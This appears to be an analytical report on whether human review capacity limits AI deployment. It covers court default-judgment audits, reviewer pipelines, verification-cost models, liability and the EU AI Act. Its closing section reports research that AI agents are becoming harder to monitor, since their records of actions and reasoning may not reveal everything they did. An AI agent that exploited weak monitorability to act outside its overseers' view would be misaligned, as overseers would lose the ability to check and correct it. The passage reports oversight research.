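AI can also help reviewers by finding the evidence they need. Courts in the United States review millions of *default judgments* a year, which are rulings made when someone sues and the other side does not respond. In Los Angeles, up to 30,000 requests a year for these judgments concern debts. The files average about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

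*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company collecting the debt. The court should have rejected 4% of the requests for judgment outright and reduced the amount in 10%. Another 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before the court ruled.

The researchers then built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and shows the supporting passages from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, allowing up to ten minutes per case. The table shows how often each group, and the assistant alone, judged a requirement correctly.

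| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 94% | 93% |

Students with the assistant were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages. They caught 17 of the 18 requests for too much money, while students without the assistant caught 11.

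The students caught most of the assistant's errors, but they sometimes followed it into mistakes they would probably have avoided alone. They were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant by itself, a difference that could be due to chance. If court staff did no better, the main reason to keep a person involved would be that someone has to answer for the decision.

The tool might improve the court's accuracy more than it saves time. Based on the study's figures, students took about 5.8 minutes to judge seven requirements without the tool and 4.3 minutes with it, so even the faster group took longer than the court's attorneys do now. The attorneys are more experienced, but they probably skip checks that the students made. Worledge and colleagues consider the study a proof of concept and say the court should test the tool with its own staff.

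If each review at the court did take 26% less time, a reviewer's load would drop from 95% to about 70%. By the earlier formula, the average wait would then fall by about 90%, as long as review times varied no more than before. But a 35% rise in filings would bring the load back to 95%. Debt collection cases are already increasing in California, and companies that buy debts may use AI to file more of them. Several judges are also considering a stricter rule on evidence, which would make each review take longer. The court could therefore use up the saved time on more cases or more careful decisions.

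### Limiting what arrives

The quickest way to shorten a queue is to raise the threshold for sending cases to people, as Meta did, though this means missing more cases that need review. When cases come from outside, an organisation can also limit how many each sender may submit. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health capped lead researchers at six grant applications a year, after at least one had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

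A quota makes senders choose their best work, and they can often judge their own work better than a reviewer can at first glance. But it restricts careful and careless people equally, and it is easy to evade where anyone can open a second account. It works better for grants, where the agency knows its applicants, than for anonymous bug reports.

Charging the sender discourages weak submissions without limiting strong ones. Some economics and finance journals have long charged authors a fee for each paper they submit. A refundable deposit would be more selective. Suppose a software project pays $500 for a real security flaw and asks for a $50 deposit, which it returns if the report is correct. If *p* is the chance that the report is correct, *B* the reward and *D* the deposit, sending it is worthwhile only if

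*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

With these amounts, sending a report pays on average only if *p*, its chance of being right, is above 9%. Someone who sends unchecked AI output with a 2% chance of being right would, on average, gain $10 in rewards and lose $49 in deposits. A careful researcher who is right 60% of the time would gain $300 and lose $20. Without the deposit, both would send their reports, and the project's volunteers would have to read them all.

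Deposits have drawbacks too. Reviewers who keep the deposit when they reject a report have a reason to reject it, so someone else should hold the money. A student may not have $50 to risk, and a person who finds a serious flaw might sell it to criminals instead of paying to report it. Charges suit submissions that mainly benefit the sender, such as papers and grant applications, but are riskier when the public needs the information, as with reports of child abuse.

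Senders can also supply some of the review capacity themselves. ICLR's authors review other papers, and Anthropic pays firms to check its security findings. But compulsory reviewers may be less careful or less expert than volunteers.

### Training more reviewers

Hiring more experts is the most obvious remedy, but it relieves the overall shortage only if the total number of experts grows. A hospital that recruits a radiologist from another hospital only moves the shortage. In the United States, radiology training takes about five years after medical school, including a first year of general clinical work, so a training post that opens in 2027 would add a radiologist in about 2032.

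AI might also reduce the supply of future experts. Gan distinguishes *execution* (producing a first version of something) from *evaluation* (judging whether it is right). Junior staff mostly do execution, and they may learn to evaluate by making mistakes and seeing what a correct result takes. If AI does the execution, organisations may hire fewer juniors, and those they hire may get less practice.

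Gan expresses the number of senior reviewers, *S*, as

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*) × *S*ₜ + *μ* × *N*ₜ₋ₗ

Each year, a share *δ* of the *S* senior reviewers leave, and a share *μ* of the *N* juniors who started *L* years earlier become senior. A fall in junior hiring has no effect on *S* for *L* years, and then *S* declines slowly. With *δ* at 3.3%, half of the eventual decline takes another 21 years.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior reviewers, 33 leave each year and 33 juniors qualify to replace them. Training takes ten years. If employers permanently cut junior hiring by 30%, the number of senior reviewers would change as follows:

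| Years after the cut | Senior reviewers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 954 |
| 20 | 914 |
| 31 | about 850 |
| Eventually | 700 |

A profession could cut hiring for a decade without a shortage of reviewers, but it could not quickly fix the shortage that followed. Hiring 30% more juniors would add no senior reviewers for ten years and only 46 after fifteen.

Gan has a separate equation for each reviewer's skill, which grows with practice and fades without it. Fewer juniors would mean fewer seniors under almost any theory, so a shortage of seniors alone would not show that AI had weakened people's judgment. Researchers would have to find that reviewers who had less practice in training make worse decisions, even where there are enough reviewers.

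Nobody has tested this prediction. Gan's data end in 2025, before people who began their careers after ChatGPT's release could have become senior. In the United States, employment has grown more slowly since 2012 in office jobs that involve more execution, but the pattern did not change after 2022. Gan also found no sign that young workers' employment suffered more in such jobs, although the data leave out people who never got hired.

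Evidence on junior hiring is mixed. Gan cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied the records of 65 million workers and found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms adopting generative AI, relative to other firms. Those firms hired fewer juniors but did not lay off more of them, and the trend in their number of senior employees did not change.

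But people can often do AI-exposed jobs from home. When Lambert and Schindler accounted for this, the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker and often disappeared. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) describe other studies that found little or no effect. One covered job advertisements in 110 economies and found that advertisements for juniors had not fallen significantly more than those for seniors.

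Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine that the firm needed more capacity, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required professional judgment. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a junior employee when the work required judgment, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also considered human oversight more important for such work, but only by 0.15 points.

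In Rost and Stephany's study, managers on average expected AI to reduce hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, though more so for juniors. The researchers had expected managers to predict more hiring of experienced staff, who could oversee the AI. Firms may act differently, but the managers' expectations give little support to the idea that employers are preparing for a large increase in human review.

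If firms keep juniors for work that requires judgment, some of the training may continue. AI tools could also let less experienced people review cases, and the Los Angeles court is considering assigning default judgments to law clerks. But inexperienced reviewers were the most likely to accept wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. An employer could have trainees judge some cases before seeing the AI's answer. If trainees did this with a fifth of their cases, the employer would give up roughly a fifth of the time that AI saves on their work.

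## Will human oversight limit AI deployment as a whole?

If AI output grows faster than the number of people who can check it, oversight could limit how much AI the whole economy can use. Catalini, Hui and Wu make the fullest case that it will in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that intelligence is becoming abundant, so economic growth will soon depend on how much of AI's work people can verify. Their model is theoretical, and they do not estimate how much verification any industry needs.

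### Two costs and four kinds of work

In the model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and data grow, and AI takes over a task once it is cheaper than a person. The cost to verify is

*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *S* is the expert's experience, and *t* is the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. A programmer finds out almost at once that a program won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth buying. A long wait makes verification expensive even if the check itself takes an hour, because the expert has to answer for the result until then. Experience lowers the cost by helping the expert foresee how things will turn out. But experienced people also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, verification costs 40%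 more.

A firm pays for verification only if it costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it would spend to be sure of the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bank would pay a person $50 to do any of the following tasks and up to $20 to check the result. The last column gives Catalini and colleagues' names for the four zones.

| Task | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
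|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a payment to an invoice | $0.10 | $1 | Safe industrial |
| Judging whether a business will repay a ten-year loan | $5 | $400 | Runaway risk |
| Repairing a jammed cash machine | $300 | $2 | Human artisan |
| Choosing which country to expand into | $1,000 | $5,000 | Pure tacit |

AI does the work in both the safe industrial and runaway risk zones, but people can afford to check that work only in the safe industrial zone.

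In the model, *agent measurability* is the share of tasks cheap enough to automate, and *human measurability* is the share cheap enough to verify. The *measurability gap* is the difference between them. The table below shows how these could change at a bank with 100 tasks.

| | Now | After AI gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial tasks | 35 | 43 |
| Runaway risk tasks | 25 | 37 |
| Human artisan tasks | 15 | 7 |
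| Pure tacit tasks | 25 | 13 |
| Agent measurability | 60% | 80% |
| Human measurability | 50% | 50% |
| Measurability gap | 10 points | 30 points |

At first, AI does 25 tasks that the bank can't afford to check, but the gap is only 10 points because human measurability also includes the 15 artisan tasks, which are easy to check but not done by AI. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the size of the runaway risk zone, rather than the gap, as the source of danger.

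When AI gets cheaper, it does 20 more tasks. People can afford to verify eight of them, so demand for oversight rises, as the Jevons argument predicts. Nobody can afford to verify the other 12, so the share of AI's tasks that people can verify falls from 58% to 54%. If AI could do all 100 tasks, the share would be 50%.

The gap widens in this example because cheaper computing lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify, an assumption on which much of the paper's conclusion depends. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes the time people need for checking as fixed by biology. The paper itself allows that better tools and simulated practice could lower the cost to verify. The assistant that sped up the law students' reviews of court files is one such tool.

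The paper also defines verification in a way that favours its conclusion. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a software test, that check counts as execution in the model. Human verification is then whatever checking machines can't yet do, so it will always look scarce next to machine work. How much of it remains in a hospital or a bank is an empirical question.

### Why firms use work that nobody has checked

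Catalini and colleagues call verification the binding constraint on growth, but they write that the bottleneck "does not stop deployment". They expect competition to push firms into using AI's work unchecked, because a firm that skips checking saves the whole cost of it and often pays for only part of the resulting damage.

Suppose a firm sells 10,000 AI-written reports a year, and 1% contain an error that costs a customer $1,000. A person can check a report for $8 and find any error in it. Checking every report would cost $80,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage, so checking is worthwhile overall. But if customers can recover only half of their losses, the firm saves $30,000 by not checking, while its customers lose $50,000. The firm would check every report only if it had to pay for more than 80% of the damage.

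Skipping the check is sometimes best for everyone. If only 0.5% of the reports had errors, checking them all would cost $80,000 and prevent $50,000 of damage. In the model, firms spend less on verification as AI becomes more reliable.

However, the model undervalues unchecked work. It counts only work that people can afford to verify as productive labour, so an unchecked report adds nothing even if it is correct, as 99% of the reports in this example are. The claim that verification caps the value of AI depends on this assumption. If the model instead counted unchecked work at its average value minus the damage it does, a shortage of verification would reduce the value of AI without capping it. Social media companies already get a lot of value from software that removes spam without anyone checking each decision.

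Catalini and colleagues worry most about rare disasters, which averages can hide. They describe a "hollow economy" in which measured output soars while undetected faults build up, and then many systems fail at once. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped drive buyers out of the US stock market within minutes, and the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing software overvalued houses. These cases show that automated systems can build up hidden risk, but not how often this would happen or how much it would cost across an economy.

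### Binding and abandoned bottlenecks

A shortage of reviewers limits AI deployment only if firms have to wait for review. Review is then a *binding bottleneck*, meaning that it limits the output of the whole process, and adding more AI doesn't raise that limit. If firms can go ahead without review, the shortage instead lowers the share of work that people check.

Suppose an insurer's AI used to draft 1,000 claim decisions a week and now drafts 3,000. Its reviewers can check 1,200 a week. Serious errors occur in 2% of drafts, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the drafts they check.

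| Per week | Before | Binding | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions drafted | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Decisions sent to customers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Share of sent decisions that a person checked | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Decisions added to the backlog | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Errors that reach customers | 4 | 5 | 41 |

A change in the number of reviewers shows most clearly whether a bottleneck is binding or abandoned. If the insurer hires someone who can check 100 decisions a week, it can send 100 more a week when the bottleneck is binding. When the bottleneck has been abandoned, the insurer still sends 3,000 decisions a week, and one or two fewer errors reach customers. Researchers could look for the same difference when reviewers go on strike or a hiring freeze begins.

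Backlogs are less reliable evidence that oversight limits deployment. An insurer that had to check every decision would soon stop drafting 1,800 a week that it couldn't send. Human review would still limit its use of AI, but the only sign would be AI that the insurer could have used and didn't.

If human review limits how many decisions the insurer can send, reviewers' pay should rise, because each extra hour of their time lets the insurer send more. If the insurer can do without them, it has little reason to pay more. But Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expensive experts where failures are costly to the firm, as in health care and finance, and to leave much other work unchecked. Average pay across the economy could then rise while the share of work that is checked fell, so researchers should compare pay and that share within the same industry.

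Incidents should increase faster than output when firms abandon review, but the increase may take years to appear. Firms that check less also find fewer of their own errors, which leaves more for outsiders to find. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had invented, and opposing lawyers caught them. Abandoned review is particularly hard to recognise when firms still review in name, because their records show that all output is checked.

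Both kinds of bottleneck appear in the cases described earlier. Many of the security flaws that Anthropic's AI finds wait for human triage before they go to maintainers. The software company that doubled its pull requests per developer merged many more of them without human review. Murray observes in *Seeing real value from AI* that when AI writes more code than people can read, companies often ship it anyway.

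Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. This suggests the work of checking output holds back deployment, at least when the person using the output also suffers from its mistakes. But early models were also better at short tasks than long ones, so the same pattern could have appeared even if checking had taken no work.

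National productivity figures could eventually also help show whether human oversight is limiting AI deployment. If it is, measured growth would stay low despite rapid progress in AI, whereas growth could rise quickly if firms abandoned oversight, at least until the hidden errors caused losses. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey predicts that growth will disappoint because checking AI's output takes work. He notes that US labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to late 2025, after adjusting for how intensively firms were using workers and machines. That is consistent with oversight limiting deployment, but it may just mean that few firms were using AI for much of their work at the time.

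### What makes oversight compulsory

A firm can't abandon review if the law requires it. The best-known rule of this kind, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties themselves did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the postponement mainly gave the EU more time.

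Article 14 may affect the amount of review less than its reputation suggests. Stand-alone systems are high-risk only if they fall into one of eight areas, which include hiring, education, credit and policing. The credit rules exempt software that detects financial fraud, so Article 14 would probably not require the bank in the earlier examples to oversee its fraud scores.

Even for high-risk systems, the article generally does not require a person to check each result. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. Other companies may be able to comply by monitoring a system's overall performance, as Vara says it does, so their oversight work need not grow with the number of cases.

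Professional licensing can make human review a limit on AI use in individual cases. Where only a licensed doctor may sign a diagnosis, or only a licensed engineer may approve the plans for a bridge, an AI system's draft can't be used until that person signs it. Employers also can't relieve a shortage of reviewers by giving the job to people without a licence. But licensing usually doesn't determine how long the signer spends on the check.

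Some courts have gone further and specified how lawyers must check AI-drafted text. Frey describes a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any such text using traditional legal research. A lawyer who signs without doing the research risks punishment for a false statement, even if the text is correct. This makes review in name only riskier, though the judge still has to discover it.

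Liability, by contrast, makes unchecked work more expensive and lets the firm decide how much to check. In the example of the 10,000 reports, if a court made the firm pay all of its customers' losses, the firm would have a reason to check every report. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. They expect AI companies to start competing on how much risk they can insure, a business they call "liability as a service".

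Liability is weaker when the damage appears years later, when many people each lose too little to sue, or when the firm can't pay. A company worth $5 million has little more to lose from an error that does $500 million of damage than from one that does $5 million. Compulsory insurance helps because the insurer would have to pay and could demand checks first. An insurer might also decide that paying occasional claims is cheaper than checking. Deployment would then go ahead unchecked, but the victims would get compensation.

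Catalini and colleagues also propose a rule that would make deployment depend directly on verification. It limits the amount of AI work, *L*, to

*L* ≤ *X* / ((1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*))

where *X* is the amount of unchecked, misdirected work that society will tolerate, *τ* is how closely the AI's work follows people's intentions, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the share of its work that people can reliably verify. If *X* is 4, *τ* is 0.9 and *s* is 60%, the limit is 100 units of work. Raising the verified share to 80% would double the limit to 200, and letting it fall to 50% would cut it to 80. This would give AI companies a strong reason to pay for oversight. But regulators would need a trustworthy measure of *τ*, and a company could raise its limit by overstating either number.

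### Limits other than reviewers' time

Adding reviewers helps only if an organisation is short of reviewers' time. Hill doubts that any one resource will become the bottleneck everywhere once machine evaluation is cheap, and lists five that could limit an organisation: sound evidence, the right criteria, independent checks, attention to interpret the results, and the authority to act on them.

Suppose a bank uses AI to summarise loan applications, and one summary omits that the applicant earns most of their income in summer. Reviewers could check that summary a hundred times without discovering the omission. Hiring more reviewers would therefore achieve little, and the bank needs to give them better evidence. If reviewers do see the problem but can't stop the loan, they need the authority to do so.

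Hill expects the limit on AI deployment to differ between settings. In ambiguous or high-stakes cases, it may be the work of choosing criteria or deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Catalini and colleagues could reply that this is all verification in their broad sense, which includes steering AI as well as checking it. Hill's narrower categories are more useful to a manager, who has to know whether to hire a reviewer, fix the data or change who can make decisions.

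Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A firm may have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and renegotiate contracts before it benefits from a new model, however many reviewers it has. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that safety concerns in particular slow the spread of AI in high-stakes fields.

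Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to make sure a drug is safe. A trial is a form of verification, and it is a bottleneck because a company generally can't sell a new drug without one. But trials take so long partly because patients need time to get better or worse, so doubling the number of experts who read the results would hardly shorten them.

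Kapoor and colleagues treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, asking whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently without becoming careless. A forecast that AI deployment will wait for human oversight therefore depends on assumptions about which rules and procedures will change.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If the gap persists, AI will spread fastest where its work is easy to check, and much of the work that needs the most human judgment will stay with people for now. The runaway risk zone would then be smaller than Catalini and colleagues expect, because AI would not yet be good enough to take over many of the tasks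 in it.

### Could machine checking keep up?

Others expect AI to check its own growing output. TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, offers its model for verification as well as sorting and scoring. Hill also describes Lovén's argument that AI will make competent-looking selection, ranking and certification abundant. Lovén expects things such as legitimacy and trustworthy information to become scarce.

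Machine checking can be useful even if it catches a smaller share of the errors it sees than people do, because it can cover every decision. In the insurer example, when people check only 40% of the decisions and catch 80% of the errors in them, they catch 32% of all errors. An AI checker that examined all 3,000 decisions would do better if it caught more than 32%. If it caught half, 30 errors a week would reach customers instead of 41. If people also still checked 1,200 decisions, and caught 80% of the errors the AI had missed in those decisions, the number would fall to about 20.

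Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checking will become far cheaper than human checking, but they call AI checking an illusion of verification because the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it may share blind spots. The experiments with panels of AI judges support this concern, since the models' errors overlapped heavily. Still, a check weakened by overlapping errors has some value, and the paper's model assumes a large penalty for relying on AI checkers rather than estimating it. A firm could estimate how many errors its AI checker misses by having people review a random sample of the decisions it approved. The greater danger is that the firm skips this step and dismisses its human reviewers because the AI approved the work.

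Checking may also become harder as AI improves. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

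This finding mainly concerns agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent has spent hours moving money or changing software, the final result may not show everything it did, so a reviewer needs a reliable record of its actions and reasons. The finding doesn't make a mammogram harder to read, and people can sometimes verify a result without knowing how the AI reached it, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

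In Catalini and colleagues' model, less reliable records of AI agents' actions and reasoning would make verification more expensive, even if experts' pay and experience stayed the same. If checks took 50% longer and cost 50% more, a bank willing to spend up to $20 on a check would have to give up those that used to cost more than about $13. Switching to AI checkers would not fully avoid the problem, because software that monitors agents often relies on the same records.
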